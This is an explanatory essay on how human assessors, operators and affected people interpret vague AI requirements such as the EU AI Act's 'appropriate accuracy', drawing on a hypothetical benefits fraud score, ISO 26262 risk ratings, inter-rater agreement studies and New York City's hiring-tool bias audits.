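# Human judgement in AI assurance: interpreting vague requirements, responding to warnings and contesting automated decisions

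## What is AI assurance, and where does it depend on human judgement?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. It comes from older safety fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, where a manufacturer must make the case that a machine is safe enough before anyone may rely on it. A requirement is something a system must do or avoid, and it can appear in a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the system meets the requirement, such as test results, records of the training data, a log of past failures or interviews with the staff who use it.

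Software can do much of the measuring, but people have to decide what the measurements mean. An assessor is anyone who judges whether a system meets a requirement, including outside auditors, safety engineers and the developer's own employees. An operator is a person who works with the system and can accept, question or overrule its output. An affected person is someone the system makes decisions about, such as a patient, a job applicant or a benefit claimant. Operators and affected persons rarely write the assurance documents, but the claims in those documents often depend on them. A developer who claims that the system's mistakes will do little harm is usually assuming that an operator will catch the mistakes or that an affected person will complain.

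### A benefits agency and its fraud score

A hypothetical housing benefit agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A vendor sells the agency a model that gives each claim a fraud score. The system flags any claim that scores above a threshold and sends it to a caseworker. Each year it flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 are fraudulent.

Before the agency can use the score, an assessor has to decide whether it is "appropriately" accurate, which is roughly the wording of European Union law. The system sorts 96,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so the vendor can call it 96% accurate, but a system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The system catches three quarters of the frauds, but seven in ten of its flags are on honest people, 3,500 of them a year. The vendor could raise the threshold so that the same model flags only 1,000 claims, 700 of them fraudulent.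 It would then flag 300 honest claimants and miss 1,300 frauds. The lower threshold catches 800 more frauds and flags 3,200 more honest people, four for every extra fraud caught. Testing can establish that ratio, but somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

The caseworker is the operator. When she opens a flagged claim, she has to work out whether the flag is a false alarm, meaning a warning given when nothing is wrong. She may override the flag, which means setting it aside and paying the claim. She can show automation bias, by following a wrong flag or missing a fraud because no flag appeared, or algorithm aversion, by dismissing a correct flag. The EU's AI Act will oblige agencies to assign competent people to this role, but how well such people catch errors has to be tested.

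The claimant whose payments stop can contest the decision, which means arguing that it is wrong or unjustified and seeking its correction. An appeal is a formal procedure for doing so. Recourse means changing her own circumstances, for example by moving out of a shared address, so that the system scores her differently next time. To contest the decision, she needs some idea of what went wrong, and the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page justifies the law partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

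These decisions depend on each other. An assessor may accept the looser threshold because caseworkers will filter out the false alarms. A busy caseworker may let a doubtful flag stand because the claimant can always appeal. If the claimant then doesn't appeal, nobody has really decided whether the flag was right, because the assessor and the caseworker each relied on someone else to do it.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and delegation

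Much of the assessor's trouble comes from the word "appropriate", and it helps to separate the ways in which a requirement can be unclear.

A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. "Accuracy" could mean the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly (96%) or the share of its flags that are right (30%). The drafter can fix this by defining the term. A phrase is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Even if everyone agrees to use the share of flags that are right, and most people would call 95% appropriate and 1% inappropriate, no one can name the percentage that separates the two, and a dictionary won't supply it. A phrase delegates if the drafter deliberately leaves a choice for a regulator, a court or an expert to make later, with more facts. "Appropriate accuracy" seems to be ambiguous, vague and delegating at once, which is one reason why people who argue about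 it so often misunderstand each other.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why careful drafting cannot make a rule settle every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this the "open texture" of rules, a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A family car falls within the rule's core of settled meaning, but a child's electric toy car falls in the penumbra, where reasonable people differ and somebody has to choose. Hart traced this to two human limits. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. They wanted quiet in the park, but never weighed it against a child's pleasure in the toy. Likewise, a parliament that told officials decades ago to "examine" every benefit claim did not consider whether glancing at a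 fraud score counts as examining the claim.

Lon Fuller, Hart's American critic, thought that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined veterans mounting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to cover it. If Fuller is right, an assessor needs to know what the accuracy requirement is for before she can apply it, even in cases where the wording seems plain.

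### Rules against standards

Whether to write "appropriate" or a number is an old question in law. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. (Engineers use "standard" for a detailed technical document, which is closer to a lawyer's rule.) Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in when someone decides what the law requires. The drafter of a rule decides before people act, whereas an adjudicator applying an open-ended standard decides afterwards.

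From this he drew an argument about cost, which one can write as an inequality. Say that a rule costs D more to draft than an open-ended standard. Under the standard, each of N companies pays an extra amount a for advice on what the law demands, and each of M assessments or disputes costs an extra e to decide. The rule is cheaper overall if

N × a + M × e > D.

Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and uniform, because the same drafting work applies to many cases. When conduct is rare or varied, open-ended standards are better, since most of the work of writing detailed rules would go into cases that never arise. AI systems fit neither description well. They are numerous, but a fraud score has little in common with a surgical robot, and the technology changes so fast that a legislature would have to redraft its rules every few years. It may well be worth writing a rule for benefit-fraud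 scores, which many agencies use for much the same purpose, while keeping open-ended standards in the general law.

The best argument for vague wording is that it covers systems that nobody foresaw. The AI Act offers a fair test because it contains both specific and vague provisions. Article 5 lists specific banned practices. When apps that generate fake nude images of real people spread, the list did not clearly cover them, and legislators had to amend it in 2026. The Act's vaguer accuracy requirement needed no amendment to cover new systems. For systems not intended to make fake nude images, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) makes the new ban depend on whether the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, and it explains "adequate" partly by reference to the state of the art. The legislators were trying to make the Act clearer but still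 used open-ended words, presumably because any list of safeguards would soon have been out of date.

Precise rules also invite people to satisfy the letter. Had the law demanded 95% accuracy, the fraud score that flags nobody would have passed.

But vague requirements also carry the costs in Kaplow's inequality, which have turned out to be large. The European Parliament and Council concede that delays in producing technical standards and establishing national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they warn of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. Two agencies could buy the same fraud score and get opposite verdicts from their assessors. Vague wording also makes it hard for a claimant to tell whether an agency has breached a requirement.

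### What four vague phrases ask of an assessor

Since 1966, American vehicle-safety law has aimed to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses the same phrase. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. An engineer who applies this definition must judge what society finds acceptable, which her training has hardly prepared her to do.

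"As low as reasonably practicable" is more helpful because British courts have interpreted it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble. The employer may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. Suppose that a second check of each flagged claim would cost the benefits agency €20, or €100,000 a year, and would clear all 3,500 honest claimants before their payments stopped, at about €29 per honest claimant. Someone still has to judge whether €29 is grossly disproportionate to a family's missed rent, but the test defines what to compare and favours safety.

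Article 9 of the AI Act governs risk management for high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties. It requires that residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the provider (the company that develops the system) has taken precautions, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). It does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice, the provider is normally the first to make it. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the provider either assesses conformity itself or has a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) do it, and then declares that the system conforms.

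The Article does prescribe an order of work. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then controls those it cannot eliminate, and then informs and, where appropriate, trains the organisations that will use the system. The meaning of "technically feasible" is disputed. Read literally, the phrase excludes cost, which would make it stricter than Asquith's test, but reading it with the EU's general principle of proportionality allows cost to be considered. The law article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes the proportionality approach and is sympathetic to the Act, but it ends by calling for further guidance and delegated acts, so it does not treat the current text as sufficient.

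Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. This disclosure is useful, but the vendor of the fraud score might well report the 96% figure.

### How technical standards are meant to narrow the words

The EU intended assessors to have help interpreting these phrases. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, it has limited product laws to essential requirements and left the detail to technical bodies, as the European Ombudsman has described. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act to this product-safety tradition and contrasts the Act with the EU's other digital laws, such as its data protection regulation.

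The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. Their committees draft it, and the Commission reviews the result. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

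In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission writes that such standards "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". The word "translate" understates the judgement involved. A committee that settled how many false alarms are tolerable would be making the same choice as the assessor at the benefits agency, but for everybody at once, and most claimants have never heard of these committees. It therefore matters who sits on them and what the public can see of their work. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took this up with the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

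The standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both dates. One has arrived, which CEN-CENELEC announced in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and responsibilities that a provider keeps in place, and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the standard confers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's quality-management duty.

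A vendor can now show with some confidence that it has a sound procedure for deciding whether its fraud score is accurate enough, but no harmonised standard yet covers the decision itself. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had gone out for public comment by May 2026, according to Data Protection Report. According to the European Parliament, every standard except the one on quality management was still in development on 21 October. Even the finished standards will probably not specify that seven false alarms in ten is too many for housing benefit, because they have to serve every sector, though they can specify how to measure accuracy and what to document.

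### Guidelines on what counts as high-risk

The Commission's guidelines address whether a system is high-risk and so has to meet these requirements in the first place. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, and the Commission published a draft on 19 May. The draft contains over 130 pages of examples, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

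Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 130 pages of examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk category broadly, while Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* concludes that it has resisted pressure to do so. They differ partly because the WSGR post gives most weight to uses such as recruitment and grading, and the Mondaq article to household appliances, most of which fall outside the category. Researchers have since measured how far people differ when they sort systems into the AI Act's categories.

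The draft only partly settles whether the fraud score is high-risk. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (Freshfields, 2026) lists assessing eligibility for public benefits among the high-risk uses. The agency might object that a caseworker makes the decision, but under the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the category. The agency might also claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, but that exemption is never available to systems that profile people, and scoring claimants for likely dishonesty looks very much like profiling. It could still argue that looking for fraud is different from assessing eligibility. However, the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud in its entry on credit scoring and has no such exemption in its entry on benefits, and a lawyer could read the omission as deliberate. The high-risk reading seems stronger, though the agency's argument is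 not frivolous.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, although Freshfields expects them to shape what supervisors do. Comments on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, but the Commission still had to consult the member states' AI Board and hold another round of public consultation. It appears not to have published a final version by that autumn.

### The postponed duties

Because so much of this support was missing, legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

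The same regulation changes some of the vague terms directly. Providers had struggled to tell whether their system was a "safety component" of a product, so legislators specified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. They kept the alternative test, under which a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, so software that saves gas in a boiler may still count if a fault could cause an explosion. The 2024 text also required organisations to work towards a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The new text calls for measures to support literacy and states that no one has to guarantee any specific level. This weakens the duty but removes the need to decide what level is sufficient.

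The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which advises companies not to plan on another extension. An assessor may therefore have to rule on the fraud score in December 2027 without a harmonised standard on accuracy.

In that case she would have to interpret the text as lawyers do. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the European Commission, applies this method to a related document, the voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, which calls for "appropriate" resources and a "healthy" risk culture. The report starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns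 it all into a checklist. For the fraud score, she would get little from the ordinary meaning beyond "suitable for its use". The surrounding articles direct the assessor to the risks that remain for claimants, and the 96% is a poor guide to those. The Act's purpose of protecting fundamental rights gives her a reason to count the 3,500 honest people under suspicion and to ask what happens to them while they wait. She would still have to decide what number of wrongly suspected people is acceptable.

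## How far do experts disagree when they apply the same requirement?

A second assessor with the same fraud score and the same text of the AI Act might accept a different number of wrongly suspected people. Researchers measure inter-rater agreement by giving several assessors the same cases and counting how often their independent answers match, usually with a correction for chance. The studies of the AI Act so far are small, and they mostly concern which legal category a system belongs to, an easier question than whether a fraud score is accurate enough. Car safety is a closer parallel, because engineers there have to rate how bad a risk is.

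### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors independently sort the same 100 AI systems into high-risk and not high-risk. Each calls 20 systems high-risk. They agree on 10 of those, and agree that 70 others are not high-risk.

| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| First assessor: not high-risk | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 systems out of 100, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each had picked 20 systems at random, both would have picked a given system with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would have passed it over with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, giving an expected agreement of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.

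Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the assessors achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The low figure here reflects a disagreement that would matter to a vendor, because the second assessor agrees with only half of the first assessor's high-risk ratings.

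Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If each assessor had called 50 systems high-risk and they had again disagreed on 20, raw agreement would still have been 0.80, but chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Comparing kappas from studies with very different cases is therefore risky.

The studies below also use two measures related to kappa: Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two assessors, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles assessors who each rate only some of the cases. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Conventions differ on how much agreement is enough. The statisticians Landis and Koch called agreement "substantial" from 0.61 upwards. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, considered values above 0.8 satisfactory and would draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. A score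 of 0.65 would therefore count as substantial for Landis and Koch but be too low for Krippendorff to draw even a tentative conclusion.

### How ISO 26262 turns three ratings into a level

ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and gives engineers a procedure for applying that definition. They list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly people would be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid the harm).

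| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
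| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

The standard then has a table that converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least strict) to D (the strictest). Below A comes QM, for "quality management", which means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The table looks complicated, but one can reproduce every cell by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. (Each scale also has a zero, for harmless or practically impossible cases.)

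Each step down in any rating lowers the level by one, until it reaches QM. For example, two engineers might rate a fault that makes a car accelerate by itself in town traffic. One rates it S3, E4 and C2, which adds up to 9 and gives level C. The other agrees about controllability but thinks that a victim would probably survive (S2) and that the dangerous situation arises monthly rather than on every drive (E3). His total is 7, which gives level A. Both assessments are reasonable, and they differ by a single step on two of the ratings.

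The level determines how much work follows. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, give the example of a test that compares the finished code with the design model. The 2011 edition of the standard recommends this test at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D, where it adds considerable cost. They observe that the industry always has a reason to prefer the lower level. Her colleague may sincerely believe in his S2 rating, but it also suits his employer.

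### Twelve practitioners and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop to see how consistently practitioners make these ratings. They recruited 12 people from North America and Europe, mostly from car parts suppliers. Eight described themselves as functional safety specialists and had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262, so they should be the most likely to apply the standard uniformly. The other four were engineers who used the standard in development work.

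The vehicle was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The participants rated two hazardous events, one in which the pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist and one in which it brakes when it should not. They worked in three groups of four, and each group had 25 minutes per round to agree on its ratings. After the first round, the researchers reshuffled the groups but kept the same moderator at each table. After the second, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, and the same groups rated both events again. For the fourth round, the researchers reshuffled the groups again and kept the rules.

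| Round | Rules? | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group rated the collision QM, meaning that it needed no special safety measures, while the other two rated it C. These ratings are three levels apart, although the paper's conclusion gives the difference as two.

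The researchers expected the rules to make the groups' ratings more alike. The severity rules gave a rating for each combination of obstacle, pod speed and obstacle speed. A pod travelling below 11 km/h that hit a pedestrian moving at less than 2 km/h scored S0, meaning no injuries. A pod travelling above 16 km/h that hit a pedestrian moving faster than 2 km/h scored S3. Even with the rules, the three groups gave three different levels for each of the two events in the third round. All three had agreed on S3 for the collision's severity in the second round, but two of them moved to S2 once they had the rules.

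The groups seem to have disagreed because the rules required a speed and the description of the event did not include one. Khastgir and colleagues report that each group made its own initial assumptions about the pod and the hazard, and so arrived at different ratings. The researchers had also shortened the rules to fit the workshop, leaving out details such as the type of collision, and the participants filled those gaps themselves. One of the groups said afterwards that the rules and their parameters were still open to subjective interpretation.

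The researchers wrote no rules for rating exposure, because they and a separate set of experts thought a rating of E4 was almost certain. But for the collision, exposure ratings varied more between groups than severity or controllability ratings did. Controllability was difficult to rate because the standard bases it on the share of drivers who could avoid the harm, and the pod has no driver. The groups' controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them.

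The three groups clearly agreed only in the fourth round, when they all put the unwanted braking at level A. Even then, two groups had rated the severity S1 and the third S2. Since the level depends on a sum of ratings, the third group must have rated another factor lower. The final level alone doesn't show that the groups disagreed about why the fault deserved that much safety work.

This experiment is weak evidence of how much engineers disagree in general, because twelve people produced only three group ratings per event in each round, and discussion within a group may have hidden some individual differences. It is even weaker evidence that the rules reduced disagreement. By the fourth round everyone had already discussed the same two events three times, and no comparison group went without the rules, so the final agreement could have come from discussion alone. The experiment does show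 that experienced people can differ by two or three levels on the same event, and that a detailed rule may only shift their disagreement to the facts needed to apply it.

Other research on risk assessment has also found that experts disagree. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review by Goerlandt and colleagues, which found significant differences between the results of separate expert teams in quantitative risk analysis. They also cite a test of a system for classifying the human causes of accidents. Training made assessors more consistent, but their classifications still varied significantly, both between assessors and for the same assessor over time.

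### Unclear cases under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider must first decide whether a system is prohibited, high-risk or subject only to lighter duties, which is a simpler judgement than choosing a safety level. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes AI in European industry, published the results of classifying 106 systems from ordinary company departments using the draft texts of the Act. It classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%). The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had estimated 5% to 15%.

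Systems in some business functions were harder to classify than in others. In human resources, nine out of ten systems were high-risk, and in marketing and sales 13 out of 14 were low-risk, but in accounting and finance seven out of ten were unclear. Sometimes a single word caused the doubt. The drafts treated software that allocates "tasks" to workers as high-risk, and appliedAI could not tell whether a suggested route for a truck driver is a task. It proposed that the answer should depend on whether the driver faces negative consequences for ignoring the suggestion. Another system used a camera on a bridge to look for damage on passing trains. The camera is not part of the train, but people could get hurt if it misses a fault, so it is debatable whether it is a "safety component". The 2026 amendment says more about what a safety function is, but it doesn't obviously settle what counts as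 part of the train.

appliedAI published only one verdict for each system, so these figures show where two assessors would probably differ but do not measure disagreement. It expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, but in its discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases looked as if they could fall into the lower category. It also hoped the negotiators would adopt its proposals for clearer wording, which gave it some reason to highlight doubtful cases. It admits that some of its descriptions were too short to allow a clear answer.

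### Lawyers and non-lawyers on the same cases

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement among 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Participants sorted eight one-sentence descriptions of AI systems into the four risk levels in the Commission's 2021 draft: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The researchers called four of the cases obvious, because the draft mentioned them, and took four difficult ones from the literature. Each participant classified four cases using the text of the draft and the other four using a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a risk level.

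The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each combination.

| | Legal background | Other background | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases, text only | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Obvious cases, decision tree | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Difficult cases, text only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Difficult cases, decision tree | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

Every value falls well short of Krippendorff's 0.67 threshold, even for lawyers judging obvious cases. The tree helped non-lawyers agree on the obvious cases. On the difficult ones, everyone agreed less when they used it, and the non-lawyers agreed no more than they would by chance.

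Hanif and colleagues suspect that lawyers classify systems by intuition and that the tree interferes with this. The tree's design may also be part of the problem. Its first question is whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", a phrase about as vague as any in the Act. A lawyer reading the Act can go straight to the list of high-risk uses, but a user of the tree has to answer this question before reaching the more concrete ones. One participant asked when harm becomes significant, which the tree does not explain.

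The researchers also report that the tree raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9% on the obvious cases, for which the draft supplied a right answer. Their design implies 32 answers under each condition, so right answers rose from 21 to 23, with one more from the lawyers and one more from everybody else. That gain is too small to show that the tree works. More strikingly, when the lawyers read the text, they got only 10 of 14 answers right on cases the researchers had chosen for being obvious.

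One of those obvious cases was a system that recognises patients' emotions. The researchers classified it as high-risk, but nearly half of the participants who used the tree chose limited risk because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. For software that transcribes speech, participants disagreed about whether it interacts with people closely enough to need a transparency notice, the requirement that separates limited from minimal risk. Automated tools also have trouble at this boundary. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tests such tools on the same sorting task, reports that the Act does not clearly define limited and minimal cases and that the choice of keywords can change the answer.

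With 16 participants and eight cases, a few different answers could have changed these values noticeably. The final Act also differs from the draft, and the Commission has since published draft guidelines with examples that these participants lacked. The 0.32 figure is therefore not a reliable measure of agreement about the AI Act today, but it is reasonable evidence that people with relevant expertise can read the same legal text and choose different categories.

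### When people report difficulty

Engineers who classify their own products have an advantage over the participants in the decision-tree study, because they know what the product does. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Each used a web tool to classify an AI system under the final text of the Act. The researchers watched 11 of them and collected usage data and questionnaires from the other 67. Because the participants classified different systems, the study does not report how often they agreed.

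The study does report that 21 of the 67 participants said they had struggled with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asked whether other EU product laws cover the system and require an outside body to assess it. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of about 20 pieces of legislation. Ten of the first 11 participants answered a follow-up survey, and only five of those ten felt confident using the tool without help.

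Counting complaints probably understates the problem. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner point out that an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from the EU's machinery law may apply that definition to the AI Act, which defines it differently, and misclassify the system without noticing. Such an engineer would report no difficulty. They also saw participants answer the questions on prohibited practices by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the questions were about its intended use. Others were unsure and continued with an answer that might have been wrong. The team collected its data before the Commission published its guidelines on what counts as an AI system in February 2025 and its later draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

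### What training can achieve

Agreement can be much higher when assessors train together on a narrow task. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted these by whether each one addresses a risk specific to AI, prescribes a process or requires a document. Before classifying the whole set, they practised on 21 of the requirements, comparing answers and revising their written instructions until agreement reached 0.61.

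Fleiss' kappa for the final sorting was 0.69. It was highest for requirements that demand a document (0.73) and lowest for those that address an AI risk (0.61), which take more judgement to recognise. Agreement varied widely between pairs of raters, with kappas from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters had already discussed the practice requirements, which made up nearly a quarter of the full set they later rated, so the final figures may slightly overstate their agreement.

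Comparing these four raters with the 16 people in the decision-tree study would be unfair, because sorting a sentence by type is easier than judging a product, and the four came from the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI engineering and research. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues say that agreement within such a group shows that others can apply the instructions consistently, not that the classification is correct. The majority vote put all 18 requirements in Article 9 under process, including the requirement that residual risk be acceptable, which a lawyer might well say is about risk.

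### Error, missing facts and values

The remedy for a low kappa depends on why people disagreed, which kappa does not measure. The engineer who applies the machinery law's definition has made an error, and she would presumably change her answer if a colleague showed her the definition in the AI Act. Training and worked examples help with such errors. Users of the web tool that Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built opened the definitions and examples more than any other kind of help.

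Much of the disagreement about the pod seems to come from missing information. A group that imagined a collision at 10 km/h and a group that imagined one at 20 km/h could have agreed completely about how dangerous each would be. One of the groups told Khastgir and colleagues that experts from different cultures see severity and exposure differently, but this may often be due to context rather than values. A Swedish engineer and a Spanish one will rate exposure to icy roads differently, and both can be right about the roads they know, so they need to be told where the manufacturer will sell the car.

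Assessors can also disagree when they know the facts and have read the text correctly. Hanif and colleagues asked about a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going. Some participants would have banned it because they thought pushing tired people to drive longer offends human dignity. Others thought it could benefit drivers and employers, and called it high-risk. Evidence on whether the sound prevents crashes or merely lengthens shifts might change some participants' minds, but those who object to treating drivers this way would still object even if crashes fell. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited, which is hard to explain as a simple misreading.

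One can often separate these causes by asking assessors to write down their assumptions, giving them all the same facts and passages of law, and having them rate the case again. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from wording that supports more than one reading or from a difference in values, and more expertise won't remove it. Two assessors of the housing benefit score might agree on how many honest claimants the looser threshold flags for every extra fraud it catches, but disagree about whether catching the fraud justifies flagging those claimants. Neither has made a mistake that the other could point out. Averaging their ratings would give them a common number, but no reason to think it was right.

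Such disagreement can be unfair to the people it affects. A vendor whose system happens to go to the stricter assessor has a fair complaint, and so does a claimant whose agency happened to use the more lenient one. Disagreement can still be useful because it exposes a choice that a single assessor would have made unnoticed, which is a good argument for recording dissent.

### Whether agreement shows that assessors are right

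Assessors can be consistent, which researchers call reliability, without being correct, which they call validity. Two assessors who both measure overall accuracy would agree that the fraud score passes, but they would also agree that a system that flags nobody passes. Khastgir and colleagues did not test the validity of their rules, and they told participants not to question it. Some of the rules look doubtful. With less than a second before a collision, a pod moving at under 11 km/h counts as harder to control than one moving at 11 to 16 km/h, so three groups that followed the rules faithfully would have agreed on an answer that is hard to defend.

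Disagreement limits how often assessors can be right. In the example with 100 systems, the two assessors gave opposite answers on 20. If each system is either high-risk or not, one assessor was wrong each time they differed, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90%. It could be far lower, since both may have been wrong about some of the 80 systems they agreed on.

Agreement between assessors is stronger evidence for an answer when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of two assessors gets 80% of cases right and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if they learned the same mistakes on a training course, they will always agree and still be right only 80% of the time. A shared employer or commercial interest can have the same effect. Car manufacturers all save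 money when a hazard gets a lower level, so agreement among their engineers that a hazard is only an A is weaker evidence than the same verdict from people with no financial interest in it.

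## How do auditors settle what a vague rule requires?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission independent bias audits of certain hiring software and to publish the results. The statute, Local Law 144, was the first to order such audits of commercial AI systems, and its wording leaves many important choices to employers and auditors. New York's auditors are paid by clients who would rather not publish bad news, so the law is a better test of how people interpret vague requirements at work than the workshop where engineers rated the driverless pod and lost nothing by disagreeing.

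### What the law orders

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores CVs or recorded interviews. According to DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the law by Groves and colleagues, reports that breaches carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

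The audit has to include a figure called the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The ratio for women is

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

Auditors calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

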